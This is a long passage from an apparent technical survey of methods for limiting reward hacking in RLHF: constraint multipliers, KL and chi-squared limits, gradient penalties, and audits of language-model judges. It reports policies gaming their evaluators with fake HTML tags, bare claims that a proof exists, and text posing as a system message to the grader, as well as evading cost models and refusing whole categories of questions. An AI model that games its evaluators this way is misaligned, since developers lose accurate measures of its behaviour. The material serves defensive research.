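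In the third round, $\lambda$ started at 1 and the step size $\alpha$ was 0.04. An average cost of −1 would be 2 above the limit, so the update would raise $\lambda$ by about 8%.

After three rounds, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model's Elo score, a rating based on pairwise preferences, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the trained model's response over the original's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because the researchers also collected new labels and trained new reward and cost models in each round, and from the second round they added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

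A comparison with fixed penalties better isolates the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained policies on $r - \nu c$ with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but in GPT-4 evaluations they still improved the model less than the adjustable penalty did.

A finer search might have found a better fixed weight, but even the ideal one can't hold the violation rate between zero and 100%. If a violation brings exactly as much reward as the penalty removes, a policy that always violates scores the same as one that never does. An adjustable multiplier instead rises or falls until the rate returns to the limit.

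Later work has tried to reduce the computing resources the method needs. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the memory and computing time needed to train a reward model, a cost model and a policy, and proposes an alternative based on DPO. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO (Kim et al., 2025), which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach to models that also take images as input.

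### Reward models that are useful up to a point

A constraint can also limit exploitation of the reward itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied rewards made up of several scores, each tracking quality only up to a threshold. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One score, METEOR, measured how much the model's reply overlapped with the reply in the dataset, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question.

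They used the average of six other automatic measures as a stand-in for true quality. Three measured overlap with the dataset's reply and three measured diversity. They chose these six because training on either score eventually made the average worse, not because the average matched human judgement.

When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on one score at a time, quality rose and then fell, and they took the score at the peak as its threshold. They then used all the runs to fit a surface showing quality as a function of both scores, which peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate thresholds. They attribute this difference to correlation between the scores, since training on one also moves the other. They did not vary the correlation to test this, but thresholds from the surface worked better in training than the separate ones.

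Their best method rewarded the policy mainly for staying close to the original model and required each score to equal its threshold. Each constraint's multiplier is positive while the score is too low, so training raises the score, and turns negative if the score overshoots. A version that only required the scores to reach their thresholds did almost as well, though its intent score drifted past the threshold.

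Averaged over five runs, both versions reached higher final quality than ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The researchers used ten runs to find good weights for PPO, as many as they had used to find the thresholds. Those weights suited only the training length they were tuned for. When training lasted three times as long, the constrained method was more stable.

A third version maximised the scores while keeping them below their thresholds. It did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training, because the reward and the constraints conflicted.

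They also found thresholds within a single run, using the Nelder–Mead search method. With two scores, the method keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds, trains the policy to reach each pair and measures the resulting quality. It then replaces the worst pair, usually with a point on the opposite side of the other two. This run took 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one. The search sometimes stopped at a local peak. The range of achievable thresholds was also small, so the starting candidates might already have been good.

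In a further experiment with three scores, the single-run method again beat PPO. However, the added score, BLEU, was also one of the six measures of quality, so the reward included part of the evaluation.

### Limiting an estimate of exploitation

If a developer could measure exploitation directly, the constraint could limit exploitation itself. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate exploitation after training. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained policy and four from the model before reinforcement learning, and train a network to pick out the trained policy's response. The network's score approximates what training rewarded. A sparse autoencoder then breaks the network's internal activity into simpler features, so that the score can be written as a sum of their contributions.

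The next step uses a small set of responses, typically 100 to 500, that are known to exploit the evaluator. A feature counts as exploitative if it raises the score on these responses by at least two standard deviations more than usual. This divides the reconstructed reward into a clean part and an exploitative part. In the constrained version, further training maximises the clean part while an adjustable multiplier limits the average exploitative part, typically to 10–20% of its original value.

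The next table compares this version with other methods. The first two result columns come from a test with a known true reward, and the last comes from a separate test on harmless prompts. InfoRM, an earlier approach to training reward models, did best among the existing defences on these measures.

| Method | True reward | Proxy reward minus true reward | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
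| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Clean part, fixed penalty on exploitation | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Clean part, limit on exploitation | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |

Simply removing the exploitative part from the reward produced about 83% of the constrained version's gain in true reward. The fixed penalty did as well as the limit, so the main benefit came from identifying the features. With the multiplier, the developer doesn't have to tune a penalty but still has to choose the limit.

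Beigi and colleagues write that the constraint guarantees exploitation stays below the limit once training converges. That guarantee covers only their estimate of exploitation, so a policy could stay below the limit while exploiting something that the labelled examples didn't include.

### Choosing a limit

Setting a reward threshold requires some measure of target quality, because you can't tell from the reward alone where quality starts to fall. In the experiment by Moskovitz and colleagues, thresholds only 10% too high let the policy exploit the scores, and thresholds 10% too low made quality level off early. They suggest pausing training occasionally to collect human ratings or feedback from another model.

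*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused their method with a reward model based on a language model. It compared several training runs with a gold model to find the threshold, then chose the most cautious value. This makes exploitation less likely but may sacrifice some achievable quality.

A limit on violations seems easier to set, since a developer can simply decide that 10% is acceptable. But $\lambda$ responds to the measured rate, which includes the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses. If the true violation rate is $v$, the measured rate is

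$$0.8v + 0.05(1-v) = 0.05 + 0.75v$$

A measured rate of 0.10 then corresponds to a true rate of about 6.7%. Eliminating every violation would not be enough to meet a limit of 0.04, so $\lambda$ would keep rising until the policy also avoided the acceptable responses that the judge wrongly flags. Yue and Vance's policies, which stopped answering questions about former states, show how much a policy can lose this way. In its version of Safe RLHF, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the multiplier a fixed maximum, which would at least keep the penalty from growing indefinitely.

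### Multipliers that overshoot

Each update adds to the previous value of $\lambda$, so the penalty reflects past violations as well as current ones. It can stay high after the policy has complied, making the policy too cautious, and then fall so far that violations return.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that the method reaches the best policy in the limit of infinite data. But Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers the average of the policies and multipliers over training when the updates alternate, as they do in practice. Developers normally deploy the final policy, which may be at a high or low point of a cycle.

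Moskovitz and colleagues made three changes to steady the multipliers. They kept each multiplier's influence within fixed bounds, and they used little momentum, so that earlier updates had less effect on later ones. They also measured violations from the rewards the policy received rather than from the algorithm's predictions of future reward, which were inaccurate early in training.

Dai and colleagues used a moving average of the cost and divided the policy's update by $1 + \lambda$, so that a large penalty didn't cause a large update. But their logarithmic rule makes a small multiplier slow to recover. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the excess that raised the multiplier by 8% in the earlier example would raise it by only 0.8%.

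*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight. It subtracts this weight times $\max(J_C - d, 0)$, so the penalty applies only when the average cost is over the limit. A fixed weight can't oscillate, but it has to be large enough to outweigh the reward from violations, so some tuning is still needed.

### Averages that conceal severe violations

A policy can meet an average limit while many of its responses are harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which is below a limit of 0, although the second response is unsafe. The paper calls this safety compensation. It also reports a real model whose average cost was below the limit although nearly half of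 its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint didn't make that model any safer.

They replace each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so that very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. The two costs in the example become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 is over the limit. Their algorithm gives safe responses only the helpfulness reward and applies the penalty only to unsafe ones. The number of unsafe responses then fell during training, even for the model that already met the average limit.

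Because the new average can't be negative, the standard update can raise $\lambda$ but never lower it. That avoids oscillation, but a few responses that the cost model wrongly marks as unsafe could keep the penalty rising.

A stricter limit, such as the −3 that Dai and colleagues used, leaves more room for error, but low-cost responses can still offset high-cost ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes two further approaches. HC-RLHF (Chittepu et al., 2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD (Chittepu et al., 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average.

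Scoring each response as 0 for compliance or 1 for a violation also prevents very safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, but violations can still be concentrated in one topic. If 5% of prompts concern a dangerous topic and the policy violates the rule on all of them and no others, the overall rate is 0.05, half the limit in the first table. A separate limit and multiplier for that topic would catch this if the developer knows which topic to separate. This scoring also treats minor and serious violations as equal, so a developer may want a tighter limit for the worst ones.

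### When the policy exploits the cost model

The cost model is an evaluator too, and a policy may learn to lower its measured cost without causing less harm. In the table of updates, $\lambda$ fell when the violation rate dropped from 0.15 to 0.05. It would have fallen by the same amount if the policy had merely found violations the cost model couldn't detect. A higher $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem, because it also adds to the pressure to evade detection, as Wong and colleagues found with their monitors.

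To address this, Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each round on responses from the current policy. On held-out data, the first model correctly classified 95.6% of responses as safe or unsafe, but the next two classified only about 85% correctly, perhaps because the later prompts were harder. The low final rate of harmful responses is still credible because people, not the cost model, labelled those responses.

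Developers could also update the multiplier directly from human labels, since the update needs only an average. With 200 labelled responses and a true violation rate of 10%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 2 percentage points. $\lambda$ then wouldn't fall just because the cost model missed violations, although a higher $\lambda$ still wouldn't penalise responses to which the cost model gives no cost. If the multiplier rose while the cost model's measured cost was low, that would be a sign that the model was missing violations.

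Another option is to train the evaluator against the policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to fit the preference data while giving low scores to the policy's responses, which makes it less likely to overrate them. A cost model would instead need to assign high costs to the policy's responses unless the labelled data show that they are safe. This could make the policy overcautious where there are few labels.

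### Average limits compared with gates

The two kinds of constraint differ most in how they treat a response that is good overall but breaks a rule. The table gives the reward for three responses under a gate and under penalties of different sizes. The gate rejects any response with a cost above zero.

| Response | Reward before constraint | Cost | Gate | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
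| Plain, no violation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Excellent, slight lapse | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Excellent, severe violation | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −1.60 |

The gate gives the slight lapse no more reward than the severe violation. The penalty is larger for the severe violation, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ both still receive more reward than the response without a violation. Early in training, while $\lambda$ is low, an average limit may therefore reinforce violations that a gate would never reward.

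When every response to a prompt breaks the rule, a gate gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but a graded penalty still favours milder violations. With a cost of 0 or 1, the penalty is the same for every response and cancels out, so the policy learns to produce whichever violation the reward model scores highest.

There is little direct evidence on which approach works better, since neither Xu and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues compared a gate with an average limit. The choice depends mainly on the rule and how reliably it can be checked. A gate suits violations that are never acceptable and can be checked exactly, such as code that tampers with its own tests, provided the policy can pass often enough to learn. If the judge is less reliable, a moderate penalty does less damage than a gate when the judge wrongly flags a good response.

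An average limit also works for goals about rates, such as keeping needless refusals below 5%. A developer could add a 1% limit on unsafe responses, with its own multiplier, to control the balance between the two rates, which under CGPO's gates depended on the choice of optimiser. If training cannot reach a policy that meets both limits, at least one multiplier will keep rising, and the developer will have to relax a limit or improve the training data.

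## Limiting how far the model moves from its starting point

Gates and average limits depend on a judge to detect violations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) objects that such constraints replace the difficulty of designing a reward with that of designing constraints. A limit on the policy's distance from the reference policy needs no judge, because it uses only the probabilities that the two policies give to each response.

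### What a KL limit restricts

If a response has become 20 times as probable as it was under the reference policy, its log-ratio is log 20, or 3.0 nats. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]$$

A KL penalty subtracts $\beta$ times this divergence from the expected reward. A hard limit allows any divergence up to a maximum. Developers can also adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target, in which case $\beta$ acts much like a Lagrange multiplier.

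With a fixed penalty, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

If a judge overrates a response by 0.5, the error makes that response about 148 times as probable relative to the others when $\beta = 0.1$, but only 2.7 times when $\beta = 0.5$. A real improvement worth 0.5 has the same effect, so a stronger penalty limits improvement as much as exploitation.

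A hard limit has the same drawback. To raise the share of responses with some feature from $p$ to $q$, the policy needs a divergence of at least

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses contains an exploit, the model must move 2.8 nats from that policy for the exploit to appear in half of its responses. A limit of 1 nat would keep the exploit below about 22% of responses. It would also hold a correct solution below about 22% if the reference policy finds that solution once in a thousand attempts.

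The model can move much less from its starting point and still adopt an exploit that is already common. In Wang's single-judge experiment, about 33% of the smaller policy's answers were correct before training, and about 30% were wrong answers that the weaker judges accepted. If these shares were the same on every problem, making every answer correct would require a KL divergence of 1.1 nats, and making every answer wrong but accepted would require 1.2, so no practical KL limit could allow the first change and prevent the second.

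Choosing the best of $n$ responses gives a sense of scale. If no two scores tie, the chosen response's percentile $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, while a random response's percentile has density 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the chosen responses gives a divergence of

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the starting model is at most about 2.5 nats for 32 responses and 8.4 nats for the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues searched. Ties in score can only lower it.

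### CGPO's cap

CGPO's policy-gradient optimiser applies its limit to each response. Xu and colleagues multiply the gated reward by

$$\max\left(1 - \frac{\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\big)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\max}},\ 0\right)$$

They don't report their values of $\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$. The table uses 20 as an example.

| Log-ratio of the response | Share of the reward it keeps |
|---|---|
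| −5 | 125% |
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 or more | 0% |

A persuasive response with a reward of 0.88 and a log-ratio of 10 would get 0.44, less than an unchanged response with a reward of 0.50. The first row follows from the formula as printed, which gives a bonus to responses that have become less probable. The cap is stricter on long responses because log-ratios add up over tokens. A 500-token response reaches a log-ratio of 20 if its tokens average 0.04 nats each.

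Xu and colleagues write that this multiplier strictly bounds the overall divergence, but it only removes the reward for responses beyond the cap, and the policy can still produce them. Their ranking-based optimiser, CRRAFT, discards any response whose log-ratio exceeds the limit before selecting one to imitate.

Tasks with precise judges got looser limits, partly because the policy may have to explore widely to find a correct response. A reference answer or unit test also remains reliable when the policy writes in an unfamiliar way, whereas a reward model may not. General conversation required less exploration, and most of its prompts had no precise judge, so a tight limit hindered learning less and gave more protection against evaluator exploitation.

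The cap was not enough without the judges. It presumably stayed in place in the run without them, where scores on coding without examples still declined. Coding was one of the tasks with a loose cap, so a tighter one might have slowed the decline.

### When a small divergence allows a huge reward

A KL limit can fail completely if the evaluator sometimes makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the evaluator's error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. An error is heavy-tailed if this probability follows a power law such as $1/x^3$, but not if the error is normally distributed.

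The table shows why the tail matters. In each row, the policy raises the probability of a reward above $t$ to $1/t$, which adds at least about 1 to its average reward. The original probability is $1/t^3$ for the heavy tail and $e^{-t}$ for the light tail.

| $t$ | New probability of a reward above $t$ | Divergence needed, heavy tail | Divergence needed, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats |
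| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |

When errors in the reward have a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same extra reward with ever smaller divergence by producing rarer and more extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, some policy can reach any target reward within any divergence limit above zero. If true quality is light-tailed, that policy can be almost no better than the reference policy. They extend the proof to language models that write one token at a time.

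This shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think both reward and divergence are more likely to grow with an ordinary KL penalty, which could still improve true quality.

They also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. A stronger search might find worse cases.

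A bounded reward rules out this failure. CGPO's calibrated reward and a judge's probability of a pass both lie between 0 and 1, so the problem mainly concerns raw reward-model scores. A panel alone wouldn't solve it, because one judge's extreme error can dominate a mean. If three independent judges each have the $1/t^3$ tail, taking their minimum raises the divergence needed at $t = 100$ from 0.08 to 0.36 nats, but the divergence needed still falls towards zero as $t$ grows.

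Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues show that reducing the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Since $e^{U/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, errors that are independent of quality don't interfere with the preference for better responses.

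A judge that is right on average can still mislead a developer who selects for high scores. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The judge makes random errors with a variance of 4 on responses whose quality is between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. As the developer raises the score required to keep a response, nearly all the responses kept are ones from this middle range that the judge overrated. Their average quality approaches 1, the top of the range, and rises no further. The paper gives the limit as 0.

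Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. A KL penalty can't correct this dependence because the penalty isn't based on which responses the judge overrates.

### A limit on chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues propose limiting a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

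$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

Chi-squared divergence depends on the probability ratio itself, whereas KL divergence uses its logarithm, so chi-squared divergence increases much more when a rare response becomes common. In the heavy-tailed example with $t = 100$, the probability of an extreme reward rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. This change produces a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

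They start from the premise that an evaluator is useful because its rewards correlate with the true reward on responses from the reference policy. Let $r$ now stand for that correlation, which must be above zero. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy until the true reward falls below the reference policy's.

For a policy that writes one response per prompt, the guarantee takes only a few steps. Rescale the true reward $z$ and the proxy reward $\tilde z$ so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses. Then

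$$\tilde z = r z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\; e$$

where $e$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $z$. Moving from the reference policy to $\pi$ changes the average of $e$ by $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)\,e]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Solving for the true reward gives

$$\text{gain in } z \ \ge\ \frac{\text{gain in } \tilde z - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}$$

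With $r = 0.8$ and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, while a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the penalty in the proxy's original units, with a weight of $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation on reference responses. A less accurate evaluator has a lower $r$ and therefore needs a stronger penalty.

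Unlike Afrin and Shihab's result on selection, this guarantee holds no matter how the policy adapts to its evaluator. It requires labelled responses to estimate $r$, and true and proxy rewards with finite variance. It can be too cautious to be useful, because the chi-squared divergence grows quickly as the policy moves from its starting point.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood-glucose control, and on a language model trained from preferences. They report that it reduced reward hacking in all four. They also report that chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the choice of weight than KL penalties and often led to higher true reward. Part of their method concerns which situations a policy's actions lead to. That part makes no difference for a single response to a fixed prompt, so for language models the relevant change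 is replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty.

Huang and colleagues (2024) also proposed chi-squared divergence, in a method similar to DPO. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical, so the support for chi-squared limits on language models is still more mathematical than experimental.

### Keeping away from sharp peaks in the reward

Another approach steers the policy away from rewards that depend on a precise choice of its weights, without limiting how far it moves. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that exploits are often narrow peaks in the reward. For example, a judge may accept a wrong answer only when it is written in one odd format.

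Their method penalises the squared length of the gradient, the vector that shows how the training loss changes with each weight. At each step they compute the gradient $g$, shift the weights by $\varepsilon g$, and compute a second gradient $g'$ on the same responses. They then restore the weights and update them using

$$g + \gamma\,\frac{g' - g}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the GSM8K experiments $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so $g$ cancels and the policy learns from $g'$ alone. The second gradient adds little time. On another set of mathematics problems, it raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while writing the responses took 7.4 seconds.

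The theory behind the method assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards. If the evaluator gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fits poorly in mathematics, where changing a single digit can make an answer wrong. Their proof also treats responses as points in a continuous space, although text is discrete.

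The judge experiment used GSM8K to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and the 1.5B version. The judge, also the 1.5B version, was given the correct answer and scored each solution's correctness from 1 to 5. The policy also earned rewards for following a format. For comparison, other runs used a script to check the answers. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Training | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, script | 1.5B, script |
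|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The judge was easy to exploit even when it was given the correct answer. Without regularisation, the smaller policy learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the score the judge gave while accuracy fell.

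The KL penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing when the judge scored its answers, but it lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points when a script checked the answers. These results support Xu and colleagues' decision to loosen the limit for tasks with precise judges.

The gradient penalty did best in every column, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Ackermann and colleagues used a single KL weight of 0.05 on GSM8K, and they report trying two learning rates for the gradient penalty but not for the KL penalty. Each result for the larger policy comes from one run. In a separate instruction-following experiment, they tried several weights for most models, and the differences were smaller. With a 1.5B model, the gradient penalty won 29.2% of comparisons against reference responses and the KL penalty won 27.6%. With a 3B model, the figures were 59.2% and 52.8%.

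Another experiment replaced the KL penalty's reference policy with the current policy every 200 steps. In theory, $k$ rounds with weight $\beta$ lead to the same best policy as one long run with weight $\beta/k$. In practice, the resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed weight matched that rate without resets. The resets did not improve a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Pythia result suggests that exploitation depends on the path the policy takes during training as well as on how far the penalty lets it move.

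Ackermann and colleagues warn that the gradient penalty could make exploitation worse if the evaluator has a broad peak in the wrong place. The penalty would then favour that peak, and the small gradient there would be falsely reassuring. They hadn't seen this happen and didn't know of an evaluator with such a peak. But Wang's judges accepted ordinary mistakes with no odd formatting, and a judge that accepts plausible mistakes in many different wordings may well have a broad peak. The GSM8K experiment didn't test a judge that wasn't given the correct answer.

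### What a limit adds to a panel

Coste and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for combining the two defences. They found that a panel of reward models still needed a KL penalty, but a much smaller one than a single reward model did. The chi-squared guarantee suggests that the defences work well together because a panel's scores correlate more closely with true quality, which makes it safer for the trained model to move the same distance from its starting point.

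The next table applies the guarantee to the panels from the earlier analysis of selection. It assumes that quality and each judge's errors have a variance of 1, that the errors are uncorrelated with quality on the reference policy's responses, and that the panel's mean scores are normally distributed. The gains are in standard deviations of true quality.

| Panel | Correlation with quality | Guaranteed gain, best of 4 | Guaranteed gain, best of 32 |
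|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.71 | 0.32 | None |
| Four judges, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.42 | None |
| Four independent judges | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The guarantee allows for the worst pattern of errors consistent with each correlation, so the actual gains would be larger if the errors followed a less harmful pattern. There is no guarantee for the larger search when four judges share many mistakes, so a tighter limit is most useful for panels whose judges tend to make the same mistakes.

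That protection covers average quality, but a policy can still stop answering a whole category of questions. The refusals that Yue and Vance found arose under a KL penalty. If the refusal of each of the 17 training questions about former states had a log-ratio of 5, the 17 refusals together would add only 0.11 nats to the average divergence over all 750 questions. CGPO's cap applies to each response separately, but with $\mathrm{KL}_{\max} = 20$ it would still leave such a refusal with 75% of its reward. A limit tight enough to prevent the refusals would also block many useful changes of the same size.

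## Testing the judges before training and watching them during it

Limiting drift slows a policy's changes but doesn't show which responses its judges overrate. Developers can find some of those responses before training by testing each judge on known kinds of bad responses. During training, they also need evidence that doesn't affect the reward.

### False acceptances by type

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how easily a policy can exploit it, because the most damaging responses may hardly ever appear in the test data. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven language-model judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the reference answer. They measured the accuracy of six of these judges on the policy's own answers, half of which were correct, and found that it ranged from 93% to 99%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was 97% accurate, yet on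 90% of problems it accepted a bare assertion that the answer was provable.

Lyu and colleagues searched the untrained policy's responses for 14 patterns, from stray symbols to text made to look like instructions to the grader, and found them in only 19 of 174,760. So a test set of ordinary responses would probably contain none.

An audit therefore needs a separate set of responses for each type of fault. Some sets can contain the policy's own mistakes, sorted by kind, and others can contain known exploits. A developer can also plant a single flaw in a good response, or change only its length, layout or tone. If a change of form raises the score, the policy may learn to make that change. Correct responses also need sorting by topic, because false rejections on one topic taught Yue and Vance's policies to stop answering.

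The types should be narrow because, within one of the 14 patterns, a judge's acceptance rate for a particular string could differ from the pattern's average by up to 67 percentage points.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a judge rejects all 150 bad responses in a test. If its true false acceptance rate is $f$, the chance of that result is $(1-f)^{150}$, which is still about 5% when $f$ is 2%. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 2% at 95% confidence. For $n$ trials without a false acceptance, the 95% upper limit on $f$ is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$.

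| Trials, no false acceptances | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 4,000 | 0.07% |

If the 150 responses cover ten types equally, each type gets only 15 trials, and the judge could still accept 18% of any one type. The formula also assumes independent trials, but 150 rewordings of one mistake aren't independent, because they mostly test whether the judge catches that mistake.

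Even if a judge accepts only 2% of bad responses, the errors can matter in a long training run. Each of Lyu and colleagues' runs produced 76,800 responses. If half were bad and the judge accepted 2% of those, it would wrongly reward 768. In their main runs, policies took up an exploit after receiving 234 to 804 rewards for it, so 768 could be enough if most went to one kind of response.

### Predicting which fault the policy will find

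A judge's fault affects training only if the policy writes responses that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow a pattern, and $f$ is the judge's acceptance rate for that pattern. The result is the number of times per step that the pattern would initially earn a reward. They estimated $p$ from 4,000 responses, about 5% as many as a training run uses.

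The researchers tested the measure by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO and no KL penalty. The patterns were too rare to matter on their own, so they first fine-tuned the policy on a set of its own correct answers in which they had replaced some answers with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, regardless of how readily the judges accepted it.

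The policy learned an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first exploit it learned was always the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that first exploit in six of the 12 runs, and the pattern's frequency alone in only two.

In six further runs, the researchers added only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their predictions before training. All six predictions were correct. The table shows three of these runs.

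| Run | Pattern | Share of responses before training | Judge's acceptance rate | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of expert analysis | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 |
| 1 | Assertion that a proof exists | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Never |
| 2 | Assertion that a proof exists | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
| 2 | Text posing as a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |
| 3 | Stray symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
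| 3 | Opening phrase with no answer | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |

The judge's acceptance rate alone would have pointed to the wrong pattern in the first run, and frequency alone would have done so in the second.

The audit missed what happened in the third run, where the opening phrase appeared soon after the stray symbol and had replaced it by the end of training. At first the judge accepted about a fifth of responses, so both patterns beat their group's average and could spread. Once the symbol filled most groups, only a pattern that the judge accepted more often could still spread. Across all the experiments, six runs had a later exploit of this kind, so developers shouldn't ignore a rare pattern that the judge nearly always accepts.

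The researchers also repeated four of the main runs with a script that rejected one pattern. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of them. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more often than it accepted the policy's responses overall (26%), so the pattern had little advantage and didn't spread. Where the script blocked the original exploit, another appeared only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

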